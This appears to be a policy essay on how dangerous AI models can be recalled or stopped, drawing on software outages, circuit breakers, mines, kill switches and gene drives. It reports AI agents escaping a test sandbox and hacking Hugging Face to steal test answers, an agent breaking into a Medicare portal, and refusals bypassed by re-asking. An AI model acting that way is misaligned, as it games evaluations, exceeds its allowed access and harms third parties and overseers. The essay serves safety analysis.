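The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it says that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model, and that these options are "lost permanently".

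Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often remove that training, and sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The nonprofit SaferAI tested another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on offensive hacking and on biology tasks that could also help a weapons maker. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

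The main precautions therefore have to come before release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, doubling its failure rate. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent. This is probably because many of the skills used to fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, so training a model to write better code also makes it better at hacking.

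Filtering a model's training data probably gives longer-lasting protection than teaching the model to refuse. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that a model that had never learned certain facts about biological threats was hard to teach those facts later, although it could still use them if a user supplied them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case because Moonshot built it on the same base model as Kimi K3 and mainly changed the later stages of training, so anything the base model had learned about hacking may still be there.

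Moonshot also offered the model through its own apps for about eleven days before it published the weights, so it could still have stopped the model during that time if users had discovered a serious problem. Eleven days is short, but Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5 in only two. A longer hosted period would have little downside for the developer except delay, and would let outsiders test the model while the developer could still correct a mistake.

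Some people want open weights because nobody can take them away. AISI acknowledges that open weights give users a dependable base that no provider can change or retire, and let them keep their data private. After the Fable 5 stop, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Several European politicians called for models and data centres under their own countries' control. Each time a government stops a hosted model, it gives foreign customers another reason to choose a model that nobody can recall.

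### How many months could a recall gain?

If open-weight models soon catch up, recalling a hosted model only delays general access to its abilities. The length of the delay depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026) measures this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by taking an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. AISI makes similar comparisons, as does the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight models*.

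| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | Overall; Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall; Kimi K3.1 Pro a month later | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall; Amazon's Ergo, the best American model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall; average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking; GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
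| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking; GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A recall can't recover the time a model has already spent on the market, so

time gained = lag − time since release.

If the lag is 6.5 months, a recall after three days gains about 6.4 months, and one after five months gains only 1.5 months. If the lag is four months, a recall after five months gains nothing.

The Fable 5 case gives a more direct estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release. It scored 337 on Raschka's index, a level no closed model had reached before Fable 5.1 came out in September, so it had overtaken Fable 5. Even if the government had made the 12 June stop permanent, a downloadable model would have matched Fable 5's overall ability within 145 days, or just under five months. For hacking alone, the October estimate suggests six or seven months.

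The actual time could be longer. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The time could also be shorter if a rival's hosted model reaches the same level first. An official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release, but the government can't impose that condition on a company in China.

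The ability may also be cheaper once it becomes widely available. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 45 times less.

A delay of five or six months is still useful if people spend it repairing software. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A recall would only postpone such attacks unless software makers used the delay to shorten the time between publishing a fix and getting it installed.

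### What remains after an agent stops

Stopping a model does not reverse what it has already done. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves using software and the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get out. The models guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them (OpenAI, 2026).

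The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face's staff stopped it and, on 16 July, announced the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own, as The Record reported. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity inside the company but apparently didn't know about the outside victim until Hugging Face's announcement, according to Fortune (2026).

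OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, a research prototype it had never planned to release. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected machines, replace stolen credentials and advise users to change their access keys, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents had read some internal data, and nobody can make that data secret again. They had also got into four accounts on other services, using one to relay traffic and another to store data.

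Hugging Face's staff also found a practical use for a model that nobody could switch off. When they tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because records of an attack look much like preparations for one. They ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead.

The breach led two members of Congress to propose an AI Kill Switch Act, DW reported in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). But a kill switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. On 19 June, Australian time, another internal OpenAI agent, which had been researching medical spending, failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public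 files. The prime minister said it was not believed to have accessed personal information, SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems. Staff at the agency saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The agent had finished its work on the portal in the early hours of one morning, so by the time anyone looked, even an instant off switch would have made no difference.

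### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. His answer, *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), describes six properties that make this harder. It covers practical obstacles and leaves aside whether a model would resist being shut down. Recent cases illustrate each property, mostly in a mild form.

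| Property | Why it gets in the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | Harm grows faster than people can respond | Over 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in about four days |
| Imperceptibility | People don't see the harm or the growing power | The Medicare breach, unnoticed for up to 54 days |
| Robustness | There is no single part whose removal stops the system | The Hugging Face attack, controlled from a changing set of public services |
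| Dependence | People lose something they value when it stops | Users who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o |
| Defence | The system or its owners can resist | Meta's court appeals over the design of its apps |
| Expansionism | The system spreads or makes copies | LLaMA's weights, which people copied and modified |

Sourbut argues that enough of any one property can make a system very hard to unplug. Fable 5 had little of any of these properties. One company controlled it and obeyed the order. Three days was also too short for most customers to become dependent on it, although a British member of Parliament said that hospitals had already begun to use it. A model that had run hospital software for three years would be much harder to recall.

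Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble first, and thought emotional attachment might matter as much as money. The protests over GPT-4o two years later support his view. He also thought the AI systems of 2023 were not sophisticated enough to build redundancy for themselves. Newer systems can, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face moved their control channels from one service to another without human help.

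He mainly advises against building systems with these properties. He considers faster ways to shut down servers only "a minor palliative" against a system whose power grows very quickly. That seems right for a system that can spread before anyone reacts, but he undervalues fast shutdown in ordinary cases. If officials had been right about Fable 5, stopping it in hours instead of weeks would have denied attackers most of their opportunity.

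### Shutting down networks

If a dangerous AI system had copied itself to computers in many countries, no single company could stop it. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND assessed three last resorts: shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, and releasing other AI systems to hunt the dangerous one. He found serious problems with all three and concluded that existing technical tools might not be effective.

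A single country can cut its internet connection quickly. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and if they withdraw those announcements, traffic can no longer reach them. In January 2011, during mass protests, the Egyptian government made most of the country's internet providers do this within about an hour. The shutdown lasted five days, though one provider that served the stock exchange stayed online for most of that time. The OECD estimated the direct cost at about $90 million.

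A worldwide shutdown would need the same cooperation from tens of thousands of networks under nearly 200 governments. It would stop payments and much else people depend on, and officials would lose the connections they needed to coordinate the response and send out repairs. An AI model could also keep running on a disconnected computer, although it could no longer reach its other copies or new targets.

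High-altitude nuclear explosions would do far more damage. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, more than 1,400 kilometres away, and crippled several satellites. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to destroy computers across a continent would also destroy much of its power grid. Such an explosion would break the treaty against nuclear explosions in space, and a president with minutes to judge a warning might mistake it for the start of a war. An AI system sent to hunt another AI system would also have to spread across other people's computers, so it might be hard to stop too.

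Cutting power to large data centres would be a narrower measure, because the most capable models need racks of specialised chips. But this would work only for a limited time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year or less. After that, officials would also have to find home computers running comparable models.

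Any of these measures would also have to last until people had removed the system from every machine. If it had copied itself to 10,000 computers and people removed 99.9 percent of the copies, ten would remain, and one could be enough for it to spread again when the connections came back.

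## How fast must a stop work, and what must take over afterwards?

How much harm ten surviving copies could do depends on how quickly people find and stop them. Someone has to notice that something is wrong and decide to act. The order then has to reach every copy and take effect there. A stop prevents irreversible harm only if

detection + decision + reaching every copy + taking effect < time until the harm is irreversible.

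The left-hand side is the stopping time, which starts at the first sign of harm, even if nobody has noticed it. Any one stage can use up all the time available. An order to hold back a US silo missile must arrive in under five minutes, before the engine ignites. OpenAI's agent had finished with the Australian Medicare portal weeks before anyone noticed the breach.

Delay does the most damage when existing harm causes more harm, as when a program copies itself from one computer to the next. Suppose the harm is 1 unit at the first sign and doubles every ten minutes. It reaches 8 units after 30 minutes and 64 after 60. Stopping at 60 minutes instead of 30 therefore leaves eight times the harm, whereas harm that built up at a steady rate would only double. If the harm becomes irreversible at about 1,000 units, people have about 100 minutes from the first sign to stop it.

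### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software traded out of control for 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US stock market regulator's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Securities and Exchange Commission, 2013) explains what went wrong.

Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders carrying the signal started the old program on that server. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that notified Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the program since. Power Peg therefore kept trading without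 limit, and made more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares, from 212 customer orders.

The first sign came at 8:01 that morning, when Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but the emails weren't set up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Counted from the first email, the stopping time was about two and a quarter hours, and a stop in the first hour and a half would have cost almost nothing.

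Once trading began, senior staff saw large holdings build up in an account with a $2 million limit, which wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic control could have reacted in that time, but a person could not.

Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers searched for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made Power Peg run on those servers too. After the orders stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars of shares it didn't want. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with the trading loss.

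### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, security software that many large organisations run on their computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows machines a small file that described new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when Falcon's own code supplied a list of only 20. Falcon tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because the files used in them accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read it.

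CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct loss to the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages and published its estimate within five days, so the figure is only a rough guide. It also excludes smaller companies and most of the rest of the world.

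Withdrawing the file kept it from reaching more computers, but the crashed ones already had it on their disks. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, to catch malicious software that also starts early. Many computers therefore read the bad file and crashed again before they could go online and download the corrected one. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised customers to restart on a wired network, because a cable connects faster than Wi-Fi and might let the download finish before the next crash.

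If that failed, someone had to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file by hand. Machines with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key. CrowdStrike stopped the spread in 78 minutes, but customers needed about ten days to recover. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July.

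### Releasing to a few users first

Most failures at Google start when engineers change software or its settings, so the company first tries each change on a small share of traffic, called a "canary". In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20 percent of its requests but receives only 5 percent of the traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1 percent. Software can compare the canary's errors with those of the old version and, if the gap is too large, restore the old version automatically, without waiting for people to notice the fault and discuss it.

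If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1 percent of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed in the 78 minutes instead of 8.5 million. If losses had fallen in proportion, they would have been $54 million instead of $5.4 billion. The crashes began almost at once, so even a short trial would probably have revealed them.

A small release also leaves more time to act when harm grows. In the doubling example, a 1 percent release starts with 0.01 units of harm and takes about 66 minutes to reach 1 unit, the level at which a full release would start.

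| Time until the stop | Harm from a full release | Harm from a 1 percent release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 0.08 |
| 60 minutes | 64 | 0.64 |
| 100 minutes | 1,024 | 10.24 |

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that files like the one that failed were released through a separate process, designed for responding quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too and lets customers decide when to install them. But customers who wait for an update remain exposed to the attacks it would have detected.

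Small trials can miss rare faults. In a service with a million users, a 1 percent release reaches 10,000 people. If a fault affects one user in 10,000 at random, there is about a 37 percent chance that none of them will encounter it. According to Google Cloud, the navigation company Waze estimates that such trials, known as canary releases, can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Other safeguards are needed for the rest.

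A trial can also miss a fault because nothing triggers it. Google released a new feature region by region from 29 May 2025, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes. Such a change came on 12 June and caused a large outage. Knight had also installed its new code in stages over several days, but the trading programme that used it didn't open until 1 August.

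### A separate way to send the stop

Google's engineers began investigating the June outage within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had a "red button" to disable the faulty part ready after about 25 minutes and finished rolling it out within 40, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. They spent three quarters of that time preparing and delivering the stop after they knew the cause. Building and testing the button before the release could have saved some of that time.

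A channel that can deliver a stop within seconds can also deliver a mistake that quickly. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had worldwide outages in November and December 2025 after faulty changes to its settings. Its system could spread such changes around the world within seconds (InfoQ, 2026). Cloudflare now releases most changes to its settings in stages. A company could reserve a fast channel for a few simple, tested commands, such as returning to the last working version.

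The stop also needs a route that still works when the system has failed. Cloudflare's staff reached internal systems through the company's own security products, so an outage could lock out the engineers who had to fix it. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services. CrowdStrike's correction had to reach computers through the software that was crashing them. But every extra route gives attackers something to steal, which was the military's objection to a remote abort for nuclear missiles.

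### Deciding before the emergency

Stock exchanges spend little time deciding whether to halt trading because they agree in advance on what will trigger a halt. Under a US rule introduced in 2010, exchanges paused trading in certain stocks if the price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp*. Regulators later replaced those pauses with a system that blocks trades outside a moving price range, a change the industry group SIFMA supported.

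Market-wide halts stop trading in every stock. They take effect automatically, so nobody has to persuade a regulator that a fall is serious enough. For most of the trading day, exchanges stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, they close for the day. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020, during the first weeks of the pandemic.

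A preset threshold can still be wrong. A halt prevents investors who urgently need cash from selling, and some investors may rush to sell as the market approaches the threshold. When the New York Stock Exchange asked to make its market-wide halts permanent, its first proposal didn't provide for ongoing review of their design or require the exchange itself to take part in tests. The SEC asked for public comments on this and approved a revised version in 2022.

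Rehearsals show whether people and systems can carry out a stop. Nikolova's *SEC approves NYSE proposal to require certain members to take part* reported that some members of the exchange have had to join tests of the market-wide halts since 2018. Cloudflare practised its emergency access with more than 200 staff in April 2026. A rehearsal can also go wrong. After a weekend exercise in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using test data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. NORAD's training tape had caused similar confusion in 1979.

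### When off is not safe

A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a system after a stop without causing new harm. A lamp reaches one as soon as it is switched off, but some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, need power, staff or time to reach one.

| System | If it simply stops | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Feed ranking | Users may see no posts | A chronological feed |
| Share-trading software | New orders end, but existing holdings can still lose money | Disconnected, with staff managing the holdings |
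| Nuclear reactor | The fuel keeps producing heat | Shut down, with cooling |
| Driverless car | It may block traffic | Parked off the road |
| Aircraft in flight | It descends | On the ground |

At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. The tsunami then knocked out most of the backup generators. The operators couldn't keep the reactors cool enough, and the fuel melted in three of them.

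Moving to a safe state can also cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Parking at the roadside is usually safer than waiting in traffic, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

Software engineers face a similar choice when one part of a service fails. Cloudflare's systems now fall back on the last settings that worked, if they can. Otherwise some services "fail open" and carry on without the broken part, while others "fail closed" and block traffic. If the part that filters out automated visitors breaks, failing open lets in some unwanted traffic but keeps websites running. A bank might prefer to block payments when it can't check who is making them.

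### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely with particles that aircraft spray into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has used it on a large scale. It would offset warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases, so if governments offset a lot of warming this way and then stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise fast, which researchers call "termination shock".

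*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) cites climate models in which about a quarter of the eventual warming appears within a year of a sudden change, and half within a decade. If 2 °C of cooling ended at once, the world would therefore warm by about 0.5 °C in the first year and 1 °C within ten years. The ten-year increase is twice the fastest that models project for any decade under very high emissions, and it would add to any warming already under way.

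Such a large programme could end safely only if it were phased out slowly. A phase-out that kept the extra warming to 0.2 °C a decade would take 50 years for each degree of cooling, or a century for 2 °C. A programme that offset less than about 0.4 °C of warming could stop at once without exceeding that rate, so governments could test the technology at a low level and still withdraw it quickly.

Parker and Irvine think termination shock is much less likely than people often assume. About half the particles would remain after eight months, and the oceans would warm slowly. After an attack or an accident, governments would therefore have at least a few months to resume spraying before temperatures rose much. If several countries kept spare aircraft, a disaster in one region wouldn't end the cooling. They assume the equipment would cost $50 billion, plus $12.5 billion a year to run. On those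 figures, world output would have to fall by more than 90 percent before a year of spraying cost the 20 largest economies over 1 percent of their remaining output.

The months of delay are a strong point, but the backups would have to exist and work for decades. Parker and Irvine accept that governments may not build them, and cite Fukushima and the New Orleans flood defences as examples of inadequate precautions. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could also disable every country's aircraft, and rapid warming would then add to the disaster. Climate scientists are still arguing about the danger. In *‘Termination shock’*, Robock (June 2026) shared a Guardian article in which Raymond Pierrehumbert, Michael Mann and two colleagues defended their warnings.

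Backups would also make a deliberate withdrawal harder. If many countries could continue the spraying, no single country could end it. This would prevent one government from causing a sudden shock, but a poor country that suffered droughts because of the spraying might be unable to make the others stop.

### A weaker model in reserve

As hospitals and businesses come to depend on AI models, a sudden stop could cause serious harm there too. One proposal is for regulators to require AI providers to keep safer, weaker models ready as a fallback, much as hospitals must have backup power. Suppose a company uses an AI model to watch its network for attacks, and the provider learns that copies of the model may be helping the attackers. The provider would switch the company to an older model, with instructions adapted to it, and check more strictly for misuse. The company would put human experts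 on call. Both would have practised the switch beforehand.

A good fallback also makes it reasonable to stop sooner. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model running would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that stopping the model would cause customers 100 units of harm without a fallback but 20 with one. The fallback then lowers the probability of danger above which stopping is worthwhile from 10 percent to 2 percent. Officials could act on weaker evidence instead of spending hours gathering more. A provider might not pay for a fallback voluntarily, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

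The cost of keeping an older model as a backup depends on what might fail. If the fault is in the main model, the provider can stop it and run the older one on the same machines. The provider then mainly has to store and test the older model and help customers adapt. If attackers have taken over the machines, the older model needs separate ones. If it needs 40 percent as much computing power as the main model, the provider would require up to 40 percent more hardware, most of it idle.

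The fallback must also be free of the fault that led to the stop. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, customers could switch to its older models, but the company said at least one of those could reproduce the disputed hacking demonstration. An older model may also share training data or hidden flaws with the newer one, so a weaker model isn't necessarily safer.

Another objection is that a fallback may no longer work when people need it. Knight Capital's Power Peg code had been idle for nine years when it caused the firm's trading losses. Human skills can fade too. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in about 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before they started using AI. The study compared two periods rather than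 randomly chosen groups, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

Regular use is the best protection against this decay. A provider could send 1 percent of ordinary requests to the reserve model every day, which would reveal faults early but give a few users slightly worse answers. Doctors could do some examinations without AI. A fallback also needs enough people. A hospital that has replaced eight of its ten specialists with an AI model can't do all the work when the model stops, however well the remaining two have practised. It has to keep more staff than it normally needs, or decide in advance which patients can wait.

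## Can a system be built to stop by default, or to accept being stopped?

Even with a good fallback, somebody has to order the main system to stop, and the order has to get through. Engineers can avoid both requirements by making the system stop unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run. On many trains, for example, the driver has to keep pressing a pedal or answering a signal, and if she collapses, the brakes come on automatically.

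The two designs behave very differently when communications fail.

| What goes wrong | A system that runs until told to stop | A system that stops unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails | It keeps running, and nobody can stop it remotely | It runs until its permission expires |
| The operator dies or goes out of business | It keeps running | It stops |
| An enemy jams the signal | It keeps running | The enemy has stopped it |
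| A thief steals the codes | The thief can stop it | The thief can keep it running |
| Nobody notices that it is doing harm | It keeps running | It keeps running if renewal is routine |

An expiring permission suits a train better than an aircraft in flight, because a train can stop safely when the permission lapses. It is a poor fit for nuclear missiles, since an enemy could disable them by jamming the renewal signal.

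The length of each permission also affects how quickly the authority can stop the system. Suppose an authority grants 30 days at a time and renews when 10 days remain. The system will keep running through any outage shorter than 10 days. But if the authority decides to stop it by withholding the next renewal, it will run for another 10 to 30 days. Any schedule that lets the system survive a ten-day outage also lets it run for ten days after the authority has changed its mind, because the system can't distinguish a refused renewal from a broken link. An authority that needs a faster stop has to add an ordinary stop command and keep the expiry as a backup.

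### Mines with a time limit

Anti-personnel mines can kill people decades after a war because nobody can switch them off remotely. A built-in time limit can disable a mine without a remote signal. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), or Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires a time limit for all anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. Soldiers may lay mines without a time limit by hand, but normally only in a marked, fenced and guarded area that they clear before leaving. The protocol took effect in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations.

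The protocol allows at most 10 percent of the mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. It also requires each mine to have a backup that deactivates it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good. With both mechanisms, at most one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could therefore remain after 30 days, and up to 10 could still work after 120 days. If 10 percent of mines failed to destroy themselves and the two mechanisms failed independently, the backup could fail in at most one case in 100, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

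Using the battery as the backup makes the most likely fault harmless. If the battery runs out early, the mine may never destroy itself, but it also can't explode when someone steps on it. The protocol also bans fitting the mine with a booby trap that would still work after the mine had stopped working.

These limits apply to how manufacturers design and build the mines, so mines that have lain in mud or snow could fail to expire more often than the limits allow. A dead mine still contains explosive, and a farmer can't tell it from a live one. The protocol therefore requires armies to clear or fence off their minefields after the fighting, even if every mine should have expired. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that expire.

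### Kill switches in microbes

Unlike landmines, bacteria can multiply, from ten cells to billions. Biologists who engineer microbes, for instance to treat gut diseases or help crops grow, have tried making them stop by default and making them stop when triggered. For the first, they can make a microbe depend on a chemical that is rare in nature, so that it stops growing unless someone supplies the chemical. For the second, they can add a "kill switch", a set of genes that kills the cell in response to a signal or a change in its surroundings.

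*Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* describes *E. coli* bacteria with a kill switch that has two triggers. Researchers could kill the bacteria inside a mouse's gut by giving the mouse a chemical. If the bacteria left the mouse, the drop in temperature killed them.

Biologists measure failure by the "escape frequency", the share of cells that survive when they should have died. The US National Institutes of Health suggests a limit of one in 100 million. The last column below applies each escape frequency to a trillion cells, roughly the number in a litre of dense culture. The first figure comes from *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes*, and most of the others come from *Programming Next‐Generation Synthetic Biosensors by Genetic Circuit Design*.

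| Design | Escape frequency | Survivors among a trillion cells |
|---|---|---|
| 18 strains that each need the drug theophylline | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 to 29 million, perhaps fewer |
| "Deadman" and "Passcode" switches | Below 10⁻⁷ | Under 100,000 |
| The suggested US limit | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 |
| The chemical and temperature switch | Below 10⁻⁸ | Under 10,000 |
| A switch that responds to acidity | Below 10⁻¹¹ | Under 10 |
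| Three kinds of safeguard together | Below 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | About 1 at most |

The theophylline strains may escape less often than their results suggest, because most of those results were at the limit of what the test could detect. If a researcher puts a million cells on a plate without the drug and nothing grows, she knows only that fewer than about one in a million escape. Comparisons between designs are also rough. *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, which describes a switch for yeast, criticizes researchers' use of several different measures of escape.

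Kill switches fail mainly through evolution. When a random mutation breaks the switch in one cell, that cell survives while its neighbours die, and its descendants take over. According to *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria*, if a switch depends on a single gene, some cells will almost certainly escape it in a population large enough to treat a field.

Combining safeguards helps, since two independent safeguards that each fail once in a million cells would fail together only once in a trillion. But the safeguards must not share a part that one mutation could break, and each one added may slow the microbe's growth. *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* concludes that an escape rate of zero may be impossible to achieve or prove. The tests have also been short. The triple safeguard held for 14 days and the mouse-gut switch for 28, but a microbe in a field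 might have years to mutate.

### Gene drives that spread and gene drives that fade

Biologists design gene drives to spread a genetic change through a population. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A "homing" drive carries the instructions for CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use drives to make mosquitoes unable to spread malaria, or to wipe out local mosquito populations.

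If the copying always works, the drive does the animal no harm and mating is random, the share of gene copies without the drive squares in each generation. Suppose researchers release enough mosquitoes to put the drive in 1 percent of copies. After n generations, the share without it is

0.99^(2ⁿ).

The drive would reach about 28 percent of copies after five generations, 72 percent after seven and more than 99 percent after nine. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at around 1 percent. Real drives spread less efficiently, because some cells repair the cut in a way that blocks the drive. Even so, a drive could in theory alter every member of a species, as Vella, Gunning and colleagues (2017) note in *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives*.

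Other gene drives are designed to stop spreading without something to sustain them. In a "daisy chain", which Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues proposed, the drive has several parts, and each part can spread only with the help of the one before it. Nothing helps the first part to spread, so natural selection gradually removes it if its carriers leave fewer offspring. The second part then stops spreading, and eventually so does the last. Biologists could also make a drive that spreads only while people supply a synthetic chemical, but *Can a Population Targeted by a CRISPR-Based Homing Gene Drive Be Rescued?* describes such drives as still at an early stage of development.

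A third type of gene drive spreads only if it is already common. People could reverse it by releasing enough ordinary animals to push its share of the population below the threshold it needs to spread. *Modeling the mutation and reversal of engineered underdominance gene drives* gives an example in which the release would have to be about 1.75 times the size of the wild population, or about 17.5 million mosquitoes for a wild population of ten million. A smaller release would fail, and nobody can measure the threshold precisely beforehand.

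Once a homing drive has spread, researchers could release animals with a version of the target gene that CRISPR can't cut, in the hope that this version spreads and replaces the drive. If this works, every surviving animal will carry the engineered version, so the original population still won't have returned. It may not work against a drive that does its carriers little harm, because the resistant animals would have hardly any advantage.

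A second drive that cuts out the first has a similar problem, since it puts its own DNA in the gap. *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* suggests, however, that the second drive would itself disappear once it had no first drive left to attack. But this would bring back the original gene only if some animals still carried it, because selection would have no original copies to favour if the first drive had reached every animal.

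The same review describes a partial success at stopping a drive in caged mosquitoes. Populations with only the drive collapsed after six generations. When researchers added mosquitoes carrying a protein that blocks CRISPR, the population survived, but both the drive and the blocker remained in it. Designing a drive to remove itself looks more promising. *Repeat mediated excision of gene drive elements for restoring wild-type populations* (Chennuri, Zapletal and colleagues, 2024) describes a fruit fly drive that can cut itself out and leave the normal gene behind. Evolution could work against this too, because drives that lost the ability to remove themselves would outlast the others.

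### Chips that need a licence

Computer chips don't mutate, so an expiry built into them might last longer. AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how such a chip could stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence.

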